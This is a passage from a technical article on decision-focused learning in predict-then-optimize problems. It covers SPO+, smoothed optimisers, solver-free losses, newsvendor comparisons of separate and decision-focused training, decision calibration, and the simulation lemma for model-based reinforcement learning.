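together with the constraints themselves and $\lambda \ge 0$. The multiplier $\lambda_i$ measures how much the total would fall if constraint $i$ were slightly looser. In the left equation, the pull of the costs and the penalty balances the push of the constraints. By the right one, a constraint with room to spare doesn't push at all. Differentiating both with respect to $\hat{c}$ gives a system of linear equations:

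$$\begin{bmatrix} 2\gamma I & A^\top \\ \mathrm{diag}(\lambda)A & \mathrm{diag}(Az-b) \end{bmatrix} \begin{bmatrix} dz/d\hat{c} \\ d\lambda/d\hat{c} \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} -I \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

The solver has already found $z$ and $\lambda$, so only the derivatives are unknown. One of them, $dz/d\hat{c}$, is the missing middle factor. Without the penalty, the top left block of the system is zero, so the derivative is zero, or has no unique value if two decisions are tied.

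After training, Wilder and colleagues set $\gamma$ back to zero, so the driver again gets a definite route. They prove that the smoothed decision, measured by the same costs, is worse than the optimum by at most $\gamma$ times the squared diameter of the feasible set. A small $\gamma$ therefore keeps training close to the real problem. But if $\gamma$ were 0.1 in the driver's case, the sloping range would shrink to between 12.8 and 13.2, and training that started from the least-squares line would never change it.

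### A convex substitute for regret

Elmachtoub and Grigas leave the optimiser alone and replace the loss. Their substitute, called SPO+, applies to problems whose costs are linear in the unknowns. If $c$ is the observed cost vector and $z^*(c)$ the best decision for it, the loss is

$$\ell_{\text{SPO+}}(\hat{c}, c) = \max_{z \in Z}\,(c - 2\hat{c})^\top z \; + \; 2\hat{c}^\top z^*(c) \; - \; c^\top z^*(c).$$

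It is never below the hindsight regret $c^\top \hat{z} - c^\top z^*(c)$. To see this, split the cost of the chosen decision into two parts:

$$c^\top \hat{z} = (c - 2\hat{c})^\top \hat{z} + 2\hat{c}^\top \hat{z}.$$

The term $(c - 2\hat{c})^\top \hat{z}$ is at most its maximum over all feasible decisions. The remaining term, $2\hat{c}^\top \hat{z}$, is at most $2\hat{c}^\top z^*(c)$, because $\hat{z}$ minimises the predicted cost. Replacing both terms with their upper bounds and subtracting $c^\top z^*(c)$ gives the formula.

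SPO+ is also convex in the predictions, since a maximum of linear functions is convex and the other terms are linear or constant. For medium days it works out as $\max(0,\, 2p - 25)$. The losses for different predictions are as follows, with $\gamma = 1$ for the smoothed optimiser:

| Predicted minutes | Hindsight regret | Regret with the smoothed optimiser | SPO+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
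| 12 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 12.9 | 0 | 0.475 | 0.8 |
| 13.1 | 1 | 0.525 | 1.2 |
| 14 | 1 | 0.75 | 3 |
| 16 | 1 | 1 | 7 |

SPO+ falls to zero only when the prediction drops to 12.5 minutes, so it requires a safety margin of half the true difference between the two routes. Above 12.5 it keeps rising, so training can recover even from a very poor initial prediction, whereas the smoothed regret is flat again above 15. However, SPO+ penalises a prediction of 16 more than twice as heavily as one of 14, although both delay the driver by one minute.

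Gradient descent needs a slope, and SPO+ provides one (strictly a subgradient, since the loss has kinks):

$$2\left(z^*(c) - z^*(2\hat{c} - c)\right).$$

If the prediction is 14 minutes, the vector $2\hat{c} - c$ has 16 minutes for the road and 13 for the alternative, so the optimiser picks the alternative, although the road was the best choice. Subtracting the optimiser's decision from the best decision and doubling the result gives a slope of 2 for the road's predicted time and −2 for the alternative's, so training lowers the road's predicted time and raises the alternative's.

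At the minimum these slopes average zero, so $z^*(c)$ and $z^*(2\hat{c} - c)$ have the same average. If the costs are distributed symmetrically around their mean $\bar{c}$, $2\bar{c} - c$ has the same distribution as $c$, so predicting $\bar{c}$ meets this condition. Elmachtoub and Grigas prove that $\bar{c}$ is the only minimiser if the costs also have a positive density everywhere and there is more than one feasible decision. Minimising SPO+ then recovers the best decision for $\bar{c}$, if that decision is unique.

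Travel times are rarely symmetric, and this can make SPO+ lead to the wrong choice. Suppose accidents on the rainy Friday stretched the motorway trip from 20 minutes to 80 instead of 60. The motorway would then average 32 minutes, and the back road, at 30, would be the better choice. With unlimited data, least squares predicts 32, so the driver takes the back road. With SPO+, each minute added to a motorway prediction between 25 and 55 raises the loss by 2 on each of the four clear days and lowers it by 2 on Friday. The average loss is lowest at a prediction of 25 minutes, so the driver takes the motorway.

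The theorem also assumes unlimited data and an unrestricted model class. Least squares also finds the conditional mean under those assumptions, without requiring symmetry. The theorem therefore shows that SPO+ is a reasonable loss but doesn't show that it is better than squared error. Its advantage is supposed to appear when the model class is too small, and there Elmachtoub and Grigas rely on experiments. Liu and Grigas (2021), in *Risk Bounds and Calibration for a Smart Predict-then-Optimize Method*, later bounded how far hindsight regret can be from its minimum when the SPO+ loss is close to its own minimum.

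### The price of training on decisions

The most obvious drawback of training on decision quality is the extra computing time. Let $T_M$ be the time to update the model on one training case, $T_O$ the time to solve that case's optimisation problem, and $T_O'$ the time to differentiate through the solution. According to *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning*, one pass over $K$ cases takes time proportional to $K T_M$ for a two-stage pipeline, $K(T_M + T_O)$ for SPO+ and $K(T_M + T_O + T_O')$ for the smoothed optimiser.

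Mandi, Demirović and colleagues (2019), in *Smart Predict-and-Optimize for Hard Combinatorial Optimization Problems*, met this cost when they scheduled 200 tasks on 10 machines to save on electricity. Even with fractional decisions allowed, one day's schedule took between 30 and 150 seconds to solve. With 552 days of training data, a single pass took 9 hours. (If both the predictor and the optimisation problem are linear, Elmachtoub and Grigas can write the whole of SPO+ training as one linear program, but it grows with every training case.)

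Gradient descent may also stop at a model that no small change improves, even though a very different one would do better, because regret isn't convex and smoothing doesn't make it convex. SPO+ avoids this problem when the predictor is linear in its parameters, but not when it is a neural network. In the advertising task of Wilder and colleagues, the smoothed optimisation problem has local optima of its own, and the algorithm that solved it during training guarantees only half of the best possible value.

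Decision-focused training also requires more complete data. Computing hindsight regret requires the costs of both the chosen decision and the best one on the same day. A driver who records only her own trips knows the travel time of just one road per day. She could still fit a separate least-squares model to each road, using the days on which she drove it, but SPO+ cannot use a day with half of its costs missing. Liu lists unobserved costs among the main difficulties of decision-focused training, and adds that it can learn more slowly than ordinary training when the model class is well-specified.

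Predictions that no longer estimate travel times accurately can mislead even the driver if her options change. Suppose roadworks lengthen the alternative from 13 to 16 minutes. The line $7 + 4x$ still predicts 15 for heavy days, when the road takes 20, so she now takes the road and loses 4 minutes. With the new alternative, the least-squares line leads to the right choice on all three kinds of day. The model trained on decisions, which was better for the old alternative, is now worse until someone retrains it. Elmachtoub and Grigas assume that the feasible set is fixed and known, so their results don't cover such changes. Training on cases with many different alternatives would make the model less dependent on any one of them, but would also bring its goal closer to ordinary accuracy.

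### Choosing among accurate models by regret

The compromise that needs the least computation keeps ordinary squared-error training and uses regret only to select a model. Mandi and colleagues, who call it MSE-r, compute regret on a separate set of validation cases after each pass of training and keep the version of the model with the lowest regret. They choose settings such as the learning rate in the same way. This method needs no gradient through the optimiser, and it runs the solver only on the validation cases, of which they had 60, compared with 552 training cases.

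Whether MSE-r would help the driver depends on where training starts. If the line starts at zero minutes for every day and moves in small steps, it passes through predictions of about 6, 12 and 18 minutes on its way to 9, 14 and 19. Those predictions lead to the right choice every day, and MSE-r would keep one such line. If the line starts at 20 minutes for every day, its prediction for medium days falls towards 14 from above and leads to the wrong choice at every step, so MSE-r can't correct the choice on those days. Mandi and colleagues note that selection can stop results from getting worse but can't improve the learning itself. In their five large scheduling problems, SPO+ ended with 4% to 23% lower regret than MSE-r, even though a six-hour limit on solving kept it from completing one pass through the training data.

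### Mixing the two losses

Another compromise adds squared error to a decision-focused loss. *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* does this to stabilise training and to control the trade-off between prediction accuracy and decision quality.

For the driver, SPO+ alone is zero for many lines. Adding squared error with a weight of 0.1 leaves only one best line, which predicts 7.5, 12.5 and 17.5 minutes. It is the least-squares line lowered by 1.5 minutes, just enough to meet the margin that SPO+ requires on medium days. Its mean squared error is 4.25, compared with 11.67 for $7 + 4x$. It would also have led to the right choice during the roadworks, because 17.5 is above 16. A very large weight, however, would move the line almost back to the least-squares line, and the choice on medium days would again be wrong. Training on the mixture still requires the solver in every pass.

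### Training with fewer solver calls

Much recent work still trains the predictor for decision quality but tries to avoid the solver. Mandi and colleagues had already found that SPO+ performed about as well when it solved only the relaxation during training. Starting each solve from an earlier solution cut the time per pass on three test problems from 6.5–10 seconds to 1–2.5 seconds.

The dual-guided method of *A Dual Perspective on Decision-Focused Learning* goes further by subtracting a penalty from the score of each option that uses a limited resource. It is designed for problems that require picking one option from each of several groups under shared limits, such as assigning refugees to towns with limited places. Suppose two people could go to a town with one free place. Their predicted chances of finding work there are 0.8 and 0.6, and both have a 0.5 chance elsewhere. If the penalty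 for using the place is 0.2, the town scores 0.6 for the first person and 0.4 for the second, so only the first person goes there. With the right penalties, comparing the adjusted scores gives each person's best option without a solver.

These prices are the KKT multipliers, which the solver produces as a by-product. The dual-guided method holds them fixed for several passes before refreshing them. Between refreshes, it replaces each hard choice with a smooth one that puts most of the weight on the best option, so gradients are available. If it refreshes the multipliers every $U$ passes, its solving time is about $1/U$ that of SPO+.

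The method reached low regret much sooner than SPO+ or the smoothed optimiser in tests on a synthetic matching task and a knapsack task (choosing the most valuable items that fit a capacity). On the larger versions of both tasks, the smoothed optimiser eventually did slightly better, but took around 100 times as long. The method only works on problems with pick-one groups, and it needs prices that remain informative as the predictions change.

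Berden and colleagues train the model without a solver. Their loss, LAVA, uses the fact that a corner of the feasible set is optimal exactly when none of its neighbouring corners has a lower cost. Before training, they find the neighbours of the best decision for each training case. LAVA then penalises the model whenever a neighbour's predicted cost does not exceed that of the best decision by at least a small margin. The loss is convex and requires only past optimal decisions, not the costs behind them. Finding the neighbours becomes difficult in highly degenerate problems, where many constraints meet at the same corner.

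Others train a neural network to stand in for the solver. *Solver-Free Decision-Focused Learning via Neural Optimization Layers for Edge Selection* (2026) does this for hard routing problems, including some with uncertain constraints. Liu warns that a stand-in's errors feed back into the predictor's training.

Wan and Liu (2026), in *A Solver-Free Training Method for Predict-then-Optimize*, need neither a solver nor past optimal decisions. Only the direction of the predicted cost vector affects the decision, while the regret grows in proportion to the true costs. Their loss, WISE, therefore compares the prediction with the direction of the true cost vector and weights each case by that vector's length:

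$$\ell_{\text{WISE}}(\hat{c}, c) = \|c\| \cdot \left\| \hat{c} - \frac{c}{\|c\|} \right\|^2 .$$

They report decisions about as good as those of leading methods, with training times shorter by orders of magnitude.

For 1,000 training cases, 100 validation cases and 100 passes, the number of solver calls would be roughly as follows. Only the MSE-r row includes calls made to choose among models.

| Method | Solver calls |
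|---|---|
| Squared error | 0 |
| Squared error with selection by regret (MSE-r) | 10,100 |
| Smoothed optimiser | 100,000, each followed by differentiation |
| SPO+ | 101,000 |
| Dual-guided, with prices refreshed every 20 passes | 5,000 |
| LAVA | 1,000, all before training |
| WISE | 0 |

Fewer solver calls can also mean less information about the decision. LAVA, for example, never uses the size of a loss. On the rainy Friday it would favour the motorway however long the accidents lasted, because the motorway is faster four times out of five.

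WISE does take the size of the costs into account. With unlimited data and an unrestricted model class, its best prediction is proportional to the conditional mean, so it would correctly lead the driver to the back road if accidents stretched the motorway trip to 80 minutes. But its formula includes neither the feasible set nor the optimiser. If the travel times on both routes are predicted as straight-line functions of the traffic level, WISE wrongly sends her to the alternative on medium days, as least squares does.

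## When separate training is better despite an imperfect model

Decision-focused training takes more computing time than separate training and doesn't always lead to better decisions. If the model class is correct, or nearly so, separate training often gives lower regret, even when outcomes are very hard to predict. This contradicts the claim that the two-stage pipeline is justified only when its predictions are near-perfect. Kao and colleagues had already given a counterexample with linear predictors and quadratic costs. Later theorems cover many more problems, and the newsvendor's order is a simple illustration of where the advantage comes from.

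### Two ways to learn an order

Suppose again that each unsold unit costs the newsvendor 1 and each unit of unmet demand costs her 9, so her best order is the 90% quantile of demand. Daily demand follows a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$. She doesn't know $\mu$ or $\sigma$, but she has recorded the true demand on $n$ past days.

In a two-stage pipeline, she fits the distribution by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the mean and standard deviation that make her records most probable. For a normal distribution, these are the sample mean $\hat\mu$ and the sample standard deviation $\hat\sigma$, and her order is $\hat\mu + 1.28\,\hat\sigma$. The two estimates are independent, with variances of $\sigma^2/n$ and about $\sigma^2/(2n)$, so the variance of her order is about

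$$\left(1 + \frac{1.28^2}{2}\right)\frac{\sigma^2}{n} = 1.82\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

With decision-focused training, she instead picks the mean and standard deviation whose order would have cost least on the recorded days. Every possible order corresponds to some mean and standard deviation, so this amounts to picking the order with the lowest observed cost. That order is the 90% quantile of her records, which with 100 days is the 90th lowest demand. If $f(q)$ is the density of demand at the best order, here $0.1755/\sigma$, the variance is about

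$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.1}{n\,f(q)^2} = 2.92\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}.$$

Both methods find the right order with unlimited data. With limited data, their expected regret is proportional to the variance, because the expected cost is a smooth curve that is flat at its lowest point. Decision-focused training therefore has about 1.6 times the expected regret of maximum likelihood, and the newsvendor would need about 160 days of records to do as well with it as she does with maximum likelihood on 100 days.

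The expected regret is small with either method. If $\sigma$ is 20 and she has 100 days of data, it is about 0.32 a day with maximum likelihood and 0.51 with decision-focused training, while even the best order costs 35.1 a day.

Decision-focused training does worse because it ignores most of the data in the records. If 60 customers had come on one quiet day instead of 80, the 90th lowest demand would be the same, but the maximum likelihood estimates would change. Under a normal distribution, a very quiet day is evidence about how busy the busiest days get. This evidence matters more when the relevant days are rare. If each unit short costs 99, the best order is the 99% quantile, and the variances are 3.71 for separate training and 13.9 for decision-focused training, so the ratio rises to about 3.8.

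### The same example with the wrong distribution

That evidence is only valid if demand really is normal. Suppose it follows an exponential distribution instead, with many quiet days and a few very busy ones. The mean is 1, measured in hundreds of units. If a unit short costs 9, the expected cost of ordering $q$ is

$$q - 1 + 10e^{-q},$$

which is lowest at $q = \ln 10 = 2.303$.

With unlimited data, the newsvendor who assumes a normal distribution estimates both the mean and the standard deviation as 1, so she orders 2.282 and her expected cost is 0.01% above the minimum. If each unit short costs 99, she orders 3.33 when she should order 4.61, and her expected cost is 5.92, about 29% above the minimum of 4.61. The fitted normal distribution is close to the true one at the 90% level but greatly understates demand on the busiest 1% of days.

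With enough data, decision-focused training finds the right order in both cases, but at the 90% level it needs a lot of data. For large samples, the expected regret of each method, multiplied by 1,000, is approximately as follows.

| Days of data | Correct exponential model, maximum likelihood | Wrong normal model, maximum likelihood | Lowest observed cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 26.5 | 35.6 | 45.0 |
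| 1,000 | 2.65 | 3.76 | 4.50 |
| 10,000 | 0.27 | 0.58 | 0.45 |

The last column applies to decision-focused training with either model, because either one can produce any order quantity. Fitting the wrong model by maximum likelihood does better than decision-focused training until the newsvendor has about 4,300 days of data, or nearly twelve years.

At the 99% level, decision-focused training needs little data to outperform separate training. With 50 days of data, the order with the lowest observed cost equals the highest demand on record, and its expected cost is 5.46. The order from the normal model fitted by maximum likelihood has a higher expected cost, even with unlimited data. The demand, the model and its errors are the same at both levels, and only the cost of a shortage differs.

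### Faster learning in linear problems

For linear costs, Hu and colleagues compared two ways of choosing a predictor from the same model class. One is least squares, which ignores the decision. The other picks the predictor whose decisions had the lowest observed cost. They proved bounds on how quickly the regret of each falls with the number of observations $n$, under several assumptions:

- The model class contains the true conditional mean and isn't too complex.
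- The margin condition holds with some exponent $\alpha$, so near-ties between decisions are limited, and exact ties practically never occur.
- A predictor that is accurate on average is also accurate at almost every value of the features. This generally holds for linear models and for decision trees of limited depth.

Leaving out constants and logarithms, the bounds are

$$n^{-\frac{1+\alpha}{2}} \text{ for least squares} \qquad \text{and} \qquad n^{-\frac{1+\alpha}{2+\alpha}} \text{ for lowest observed cost.}$$

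If near-ties are unrestricted, $\alpha$ is 0 and both bounds are $n^{-1/2}$. With $\alpha = 1$, the bound for least squares is $n^{-1}$ and the other is $n^{-2/3}$, so using 100 times as much data divides the first by 100 but the second by only about 22.

Upper bounds alone can't establish that one method is better, since each method's actual regret could be well below its bound. Hu and colleagues therefore also proved a lower bound. If all we know about the model class is that it can produce the best decision rule, no method can guarantee a rate faster than $n^{-(1+\alpha)/(2+\alpha)}$. Least squares can be faster because it uses the stronger assumption that the class contains the true mean costs.

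The difference also appears in Hu and colleagues' small problem, where the decision $z$ is between −1 and 1 and its mean cost is $x$ times $z$. The model has the right slope but must learn where the line crosses zero. If the noise in the observed costs has variance $\sigma^2$, the expected regret of least squares with $n$ samples is exactly $\sigma^2/(2n)$. They simulated the other method 500 times at each of many sample sizes up to 2,048, and its regret fell roughly as $n^{-0.67}$, which matches the theory.

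The case without noise shows why. Least squares can then locate the line exactly from a single observation. The costs of past decisions only show that the line crosses zero somewhere between two neighbouring observations, because every crossing point in that interval would have led to the same decisions.

Hu and colleagues then tested a more realistic problem, finding the lowest-cost route across a grid with 40 road segments. The true costs were fifth-degree polynomials of five features. Minimising the observed cost directly was too difficult, so they used SPO+ instead, although their theorems don't directly apply to it. When the model contained the right polynomial terms, least squares had lower regret than SPO+. When the model was linear in the original features, and therefore wrong, SPO+ did better, but its regret could still be high.

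They also tried a kernel model, which can fit a wide range of curves. Its regret under least squares approached zero and was only slightly worse than with the correct polynomial terms, while its regret under SPO+ was higher. Part of that gap may come from the training algorithm, because the kernel version of SPO+ was so slow that they switched to an approximate method for sample sizes above 500. Still, as with the driver's straight line, enlarging a model class that is too small can help more than changing the training goal.

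A larger class can take more data to learn. Hu and colleagues show that if one assumes only that the true relationship is smooth, regret falls more slowly as data accumulate when there are more features. They also see a case for decision-focused training when the model must be simple enough to explain, such as a shallow tree, because a simple class is unlikely to contain the true relationship.

### Nonlinear costs and small errors in the model

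In nonlinear problems with a correct model class, the regret of both methods typically falls as $1/n$, so the comparison depends on the constants, such as 1.82 and 2.92 for the newsvendor. Elmachtoub and Lam proved in 2023 that separate training has the advantage in general, provided that the family of distributions contains the true one, the model is fitted by maximum likelihood, the expected cost is smooth with a unique minimum, and the sample is large.

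The argument uses the Cramér–Rao bound, which implies that no standard estimator has a lower variance than maximum likelihood in large samples. Near the best decision, regret is approximately quadratic in the errors of the estimated parameters, so an estimator with smaller errors leads to lower regret. The proof also covers problems with constraints and with features.

Besides having lower average regret, separate training is no more likely than decision-focused training to produce regret above any given threshold, a relationship known as stochastic dominance. For example, when demand is normal with a standard deviation of 20 and the newsvendor has 100 days of data, her regret exceeds 1 about 8% of the time with maximum likelihood and 16% of the time with decision-focused training.

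Elmachtoub and Lam include a third method, sample average approximation, which picks the decision with the lowest observed cost without using a model. For a single product, it gives the same order quantity as decision-focused training, but the two methods differ when several decisions share a model. Suppose two shops have independent demand from the same normal distribution, and the model correctly assumes this. The variance of each shop's order quantity, in units of $\sigma^2/n$, is then 0.91 with maximum likelihood and 1.46 with decision-focused training, both of which pool the two shops' records. It is 2.92 with sample average approximation, which treats each shop separately. According to the theory, this ranking of the methods reverses in large samples if the model class is wrong.

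In that analysis, any error in the model reverses the ranking. Almost no model is exactly right, so taken literally, the analysis would almost never favour separate training. Elmachtoub and colleagues addressed this in 2025 with results that depend on $\delta$, the extra cost of decisions made with separate training rather than decision-focused training when data are unlimited. When a normal model is fitted to exponential demand, $\delta$ is 0.0002 at the 90% level and 1.31 at the 99% level.

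They compare how often each method's regret exceeds a given threshold. As data accumulate, each method's regret approaches a limit, which is higher by $\delta$ for separate training. Apart from errors that vanish with more data, their results are roughly as follows.

| Gap $\delta$ | Thresholds between the two limits | Thresholds above both limits |
|---|---|---|
| Large | Separate training almost always exceeds them and decision-focused training almost never does | Decision-focused training exceeds them no more often |
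| Small but positive | Same as above | Separate training exceeds sufficiently high ones no more often |
| Zero, with a correct or nearly correct class | None exist | Separate training exceeds them less often |

The middle row applies only when separate training also has less sampling variation. In that case, separate training usually has slightly higher regret but is less likely to lead to an extremely bad decision.

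Elmachtoub and colleagues also find that decision-focused training has a "double benefit" when the model is clearly wrong. Its regret approaches a lower limit and fluctuates less as it does so. At the 99% level, the normal model's order of 3.33 is on a steep part of the cost curve, so an estimation error of 0.1 in the order changes the expected cost by about 0.26. At the best order of 4.61, the curve is flat, and the same error raises the expected cost by about 0.005. Errors on the steep part are as likely to lower the cost as to raise it, so to a first approximation they make regret less predictable without increasing its average.

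Lan and colleagues explain the rankings as a trade-off between bias and variance. Bias is the part of a decision's error that remains however much data there is, and variance is the part due to the particular sample. When the model's error is similar in size to the sampling noise, separate training has the lowest variance but the highest bias. Sample average approximation has almost no bias but the highest variance, and decision-focused training is in between on both.

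They tested this on a newsvendor problem with several products, in which the model assumed normal demand and the true distribution departed from it by $n^{-\alpha}$. (This $\alpha$ is unrelated to the margin condition.) They set $\alpha$ to 2, 0.5 and 0.1, which with $n = 100$ observations would mean departures of 0.0001, 0.1 and 0.63. Separate training had the lowest regret for the smallest departure, and sample average approximation had the lowest for the largest. Decision-focused training was best in the middle case, although the theory doesn't guarantee this.

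The exponential example has the same structure. After 4,300 days, the normal model's order has a systematic error of 0.02 and a sampling error of about 0.04. Separate training is better with much less data, because the sampling error dominates. With much more data, the systematic error makes it the worse choice.

### A correct class is not an accurate forecast

These theorems require the model class to be correct or nearly correct, but its predictions can still be inaccurate. In Hu and colleagues' small problem, with a noise variance of 1, even the true relationship explains only 25% of the variation in the observed costs. Any forecast of an individual cost is therefore poor, but the class is correct and least squares is the better method.

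For the driver's road, by contrast, the least-squares line through her three kinds of day explains 89% of the variation in travel times, far more than the true relationship explains in the other problem. But the model class is wrong, and she takes the wrong route on medium days if she relies on the line.

A class can also be correct without anyone knowing what produces the outcomes. If the driver estimates a separate average for every combination of weekday and weather, the class of all such averages contains the conditional mean given those features. It remains correct even if accidents make every trip unpredictable. The difficulty is collecting enough trips for each combination.

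The "only when" claim is too strong even if "near-perfect" means close to the conditional mean or distribution. Maximum likelihood does get that close with a correct model class and enough data, but separate training can be better long before then. With 30 days of normal demand, the newsvendor's order is typically off by a quarter of a standard deviation with maximum likelihood and by nearly a third with decision-focused training. These figures rely on large-sample approximations, but the result of Kao and colleagues holds for a sample of any size.

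The theorems are hard to apply in practice because nobody can confirm that a model class is exactly right, and a small error in the model can greatly affect one decision but barely affect another, as the 90% and 99% levels show. It is more practical to check whether the predictions are right on average in the cases that lead to each decision.

### Calibration for a set of decisions

Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, developed such a check for a predictor that serves many users. Their example is a service that estimates the probabilities of various skin diseases from a photograph. Hospitals that buy it offer different treatments and attach different losses to mistakes, so the service can't train its model on any one hospital's decisions.

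Full calibration would satisfy all of them, but it requires the predictions to be right on average for every possible list of probabilities, which is too many to check. With seven conditions and probabilities rounded to the nearest tenth, there are 8,008 lists, and the number grows exponentially with the number of conditions. A hospital that only decides whether to treat a patient sorts these lists into two groups, so it needs far less than full calibration.

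Zhao and colleagues call a predictor decision-calibrated for a set of cost functions if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[C(z(\hat p), \hat Y)\big] = \mathbb{E}\big[C(z(\hat p), Y)\big]$$

for every cost function $C$ in the set and every rule $z$ that would be optimal for some cost function in the set if the predictions were correct. Here $\hat p$ is the list of predicted probabilities, $\hat Y$ is an imaginary outcome drawn from it, and $Y$ is the real outcome. The left side is the cost a user expects from the forecast, and the right side is the cost she actually incurs on average.

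Under this condition, any user whose cost function is in the set knows her average cost in advance and can't lower it by switching to the rule of another user in the set. If the set contains all cost functions with at most $K$ actions, the amount of data needed to check the condition grows only polynomially with $K$ and the number of categories. The condition becomes full calibration if the set includes every possible cost function, with any number of actions.

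Zhao and colleagues satisfy the condition by correcting a finished model. Their algorithm searches for the rule whose groups have the largest average errors, shifts the predictions in each group by that group's average error, and repeats. In theory, with unlimited data, this never increases the squared error. Since the model was trained for accuracy alone and the corrections don't target a particular user's losses, the procedure fits within a two-stage pipeline.

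Applying the same idea to the driver's travel times shows why the choice of set matters. The least-squares line predicts 9, 14 and 19 minutes, but the true times are 10, 12 and 20. Since the alternative takes 13 minutes, she takes the road only on light days, when the forecast is a minute too low. On the other days the forecast averages 16.5 minutes and the true time averages 16. Correcting each group by its average error gives predictions of 10, 13.5 and 18.5. These are right on average for each group, but she still makes the wrong choice on medium days.

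Now suppose the set also includes a driver whose alternative takes 14 minutes. This driver takes the road whenever the forecast is below 14, which would be a better rule for the first driver too. The forecast averages 11.75 minutes across light and medium days, but the true average is 11. On heavy days the forecast is 18.5 and the true time is 20, so the predictions aren't calibrated for this larger set. Correcting both errors gives predictions of 9.25 for light days, 12.75 for medium days and 20 for heavy days, and the first driver now chooses correctly. Both drivers take the road on light and medium days and avoid it on heavy ones. The corrections stop there because the forecasts are right on average in each group. The forecasts for light and medium days are still off by 0.75 minutes each, but these errors don't affect either driver's choice.

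In experiments, the main benefit was knowing the cost in advance. Zhao and colleagues corrected a neural network that identifies skin lesions with about 90% accuracy, and tested it on 500 random cost functions with three actions each. About five rounds of corrections brought the predicted costs closer to the real ones, but the real costs fell only slightly and accuracy rose by 0.4 percentage points. The benefits were smaller on a standard image collection with 1,000 categories.

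The worst rule is also difficult to compute. *On Computationally Efficient Multi-Class Calibration* (2024) argues that decision calibration is computationally inefficient even for users with only two actions. Zhao and colleagues instead use gradient descent on a smoothed version of the search.

Like ordinary calibration, decision calibration does not guarantee low regret, because a forecast of 14 minutes for every day satisfies it. The guarantee compares only rules based on the forecast alone, so a driver could still do better by also looking at the traffic. It also holds on average over all cases, not for each patient or trip.

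A model can lead to good decisions without predicting their cost accurately. If a newsvendor models exponential demand as normal and orders at the 90% level, she expects a cost of 1.76 and pays 2.30 on average, but her order is almost exactly right.

A related goal is omniprediction, which means training a single predictor that each user can adapt to her own cost function without retraining it. *Decision-Relevant Forecast Calibration for Predictive Control* (Preciado, 2026) traces this goal to work by Gopalan and colleagues in 2022. The paper also describes a 2026 result by Kiyani and colleagues that identifies conditions under which treating a partly calibrated forecast as true is the best protection against the worst case that the known calibration allows.

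Preciado focuses on how calibration changes when some situations become more common. After the first correction, the driver's forecasts of 13.5 and 18.5 minutes are right on average because medium and heavy days are equally frequent. If heavy days became three times as frequent as medium ones, the forecast would average 17.25 minutes on the days she avoids the road, but the true average would be 18. Preciado shows how to find which extra checks would protect a given system against a specified range of such shifts. In a synthetic test with 240 situations, complete protection required three extra checks, and two of them removed at least 80.8% of the worst-case error in predicted performance.

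Preciado also used simulation to compare two corrections to a misspecified forecasting model. One targeted the errors that affect the chosen plan, and the other was a general correction of the same complexity that ignored the decision. The targeted correction lowered expected cost by 2.6% and the general one by 3.2%, and the general one did better in all 200 repetitions. Preciado therefore presents the method as a way to audit forecasts, not as a better way to correct them.

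## Agents that plan with a learned model

The driver's choice of road affects only one trip, but many other systems make a long series of decisions, each of which changes the situation they face next. These systems need to predict how the world responds to their actions. In model-based reinforcement learning, an agent learns a model of these responses from experience and then uses it to plan. *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Grimm, Barreto and colleagues, 2020) describes the common practice as learning the model separately from using it, which makes it a two-stage pipeline.

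Suppose a factory owner runs a machine that earns up to 1 a day. Each day the machine is in some state, such as working or broken, and she chooses an action, such as how fast to run it. The action and the state determine her reward for the day and the probability of each state tomorrow. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. The return is the sum of all future rewards, with later ones counting for less:

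$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward 69 days from now counts about half as much as one today. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the return can't exceed $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 here. The value of a state under a policy is the expected return from that state.

### An error at every step

Assume that the owner knows the rewards and only has to learn the transition probabilities. Let $P(s' \mid s)$ be the true probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ under some policy, and $\hat{P}(s' \mid s)$ the model's estimate. Suppose the two differ by at most $\varepsilon$ in total variation, which means that moving a share $\varepsilon$ of the probability between states would turn one into the other. If $V$ is the policy's true value and $\hat{V}$ its value in the model, then

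$$V(s) - \hat{V}(s) = \gamma \sum_{s'} \big(P - \hat{P}\big)(s' \mid s)\, V(s') + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat{P}(s' \mid s)\,\big(V(s') - \hat{V}(s')\big).$$

The first sum is the effect of one day's wrong probabilities. It is at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, because no two states differ in value by more than $1/(1-\gamma)$. The second sum averages the value errors in tomorrow's states, so it can't exceed the largest value error in any state. If $D$ is that largest error, then $D \le \gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma) + \gamma D$, and therefore

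$$D \le \frac{\gamma\,\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

This is the simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh introduced in work on exploration. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\varepsilon = 0.001$, the value of any policy in the model is within 9.9 of its true value. The planner picks the policy with the highest value in the model, so, as with single decisions, it can lose at most twice that error, or 19.8 out of a maximum return of 100. In a single decision with rewards between 0 and 1, the same error in the probabilities could reduce the expected reward by at most 0.002.

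The bound is so much larger because the horizon appears in it twice. A discount factor of 0.99 gives the owner a horizon of roughly 100 days. The model can be wrong on each of those days, and each mistake can affect about 100 days of rewards.

Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, point out that the usual derivation overcounts, because it lets the model misplace the same probability again and again. They track how much of the true and predicted distributions still overlap after each step, and find that the value error is at most

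$$\frac{1}{1-\gamma} - \frac{1}{1-\gamma(1-\varepsilon)}.$$

For the numbers above this gives 9.0, so the planner can lose at most 18.0. The correction matters more for larger errors. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the older bound allows a loss of 198, which is uninformative because the maximum return is 100. The newer one allows 99.5, which is still almost the entire return.

Lobel and Parr prove that no smaller bound on the value error could cover every case. The planner's loss can also be large. Suppose an owner must choose between two machines, each of which earns 1 a day until it breaks down for good. The first never breaks down, but its daily breakdown probability in the model is 0.001. The second breaks down with daily probability 0.002, but its probability in the model is slightly under 0.001. The predicted returns are both about 91, with the second machine's slightly higher, so the owner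 buys the second. Its true return is 83.5, whereas the first machine's is 100, so errors of about 0.001 in the model's probabilities lose her 16.5.

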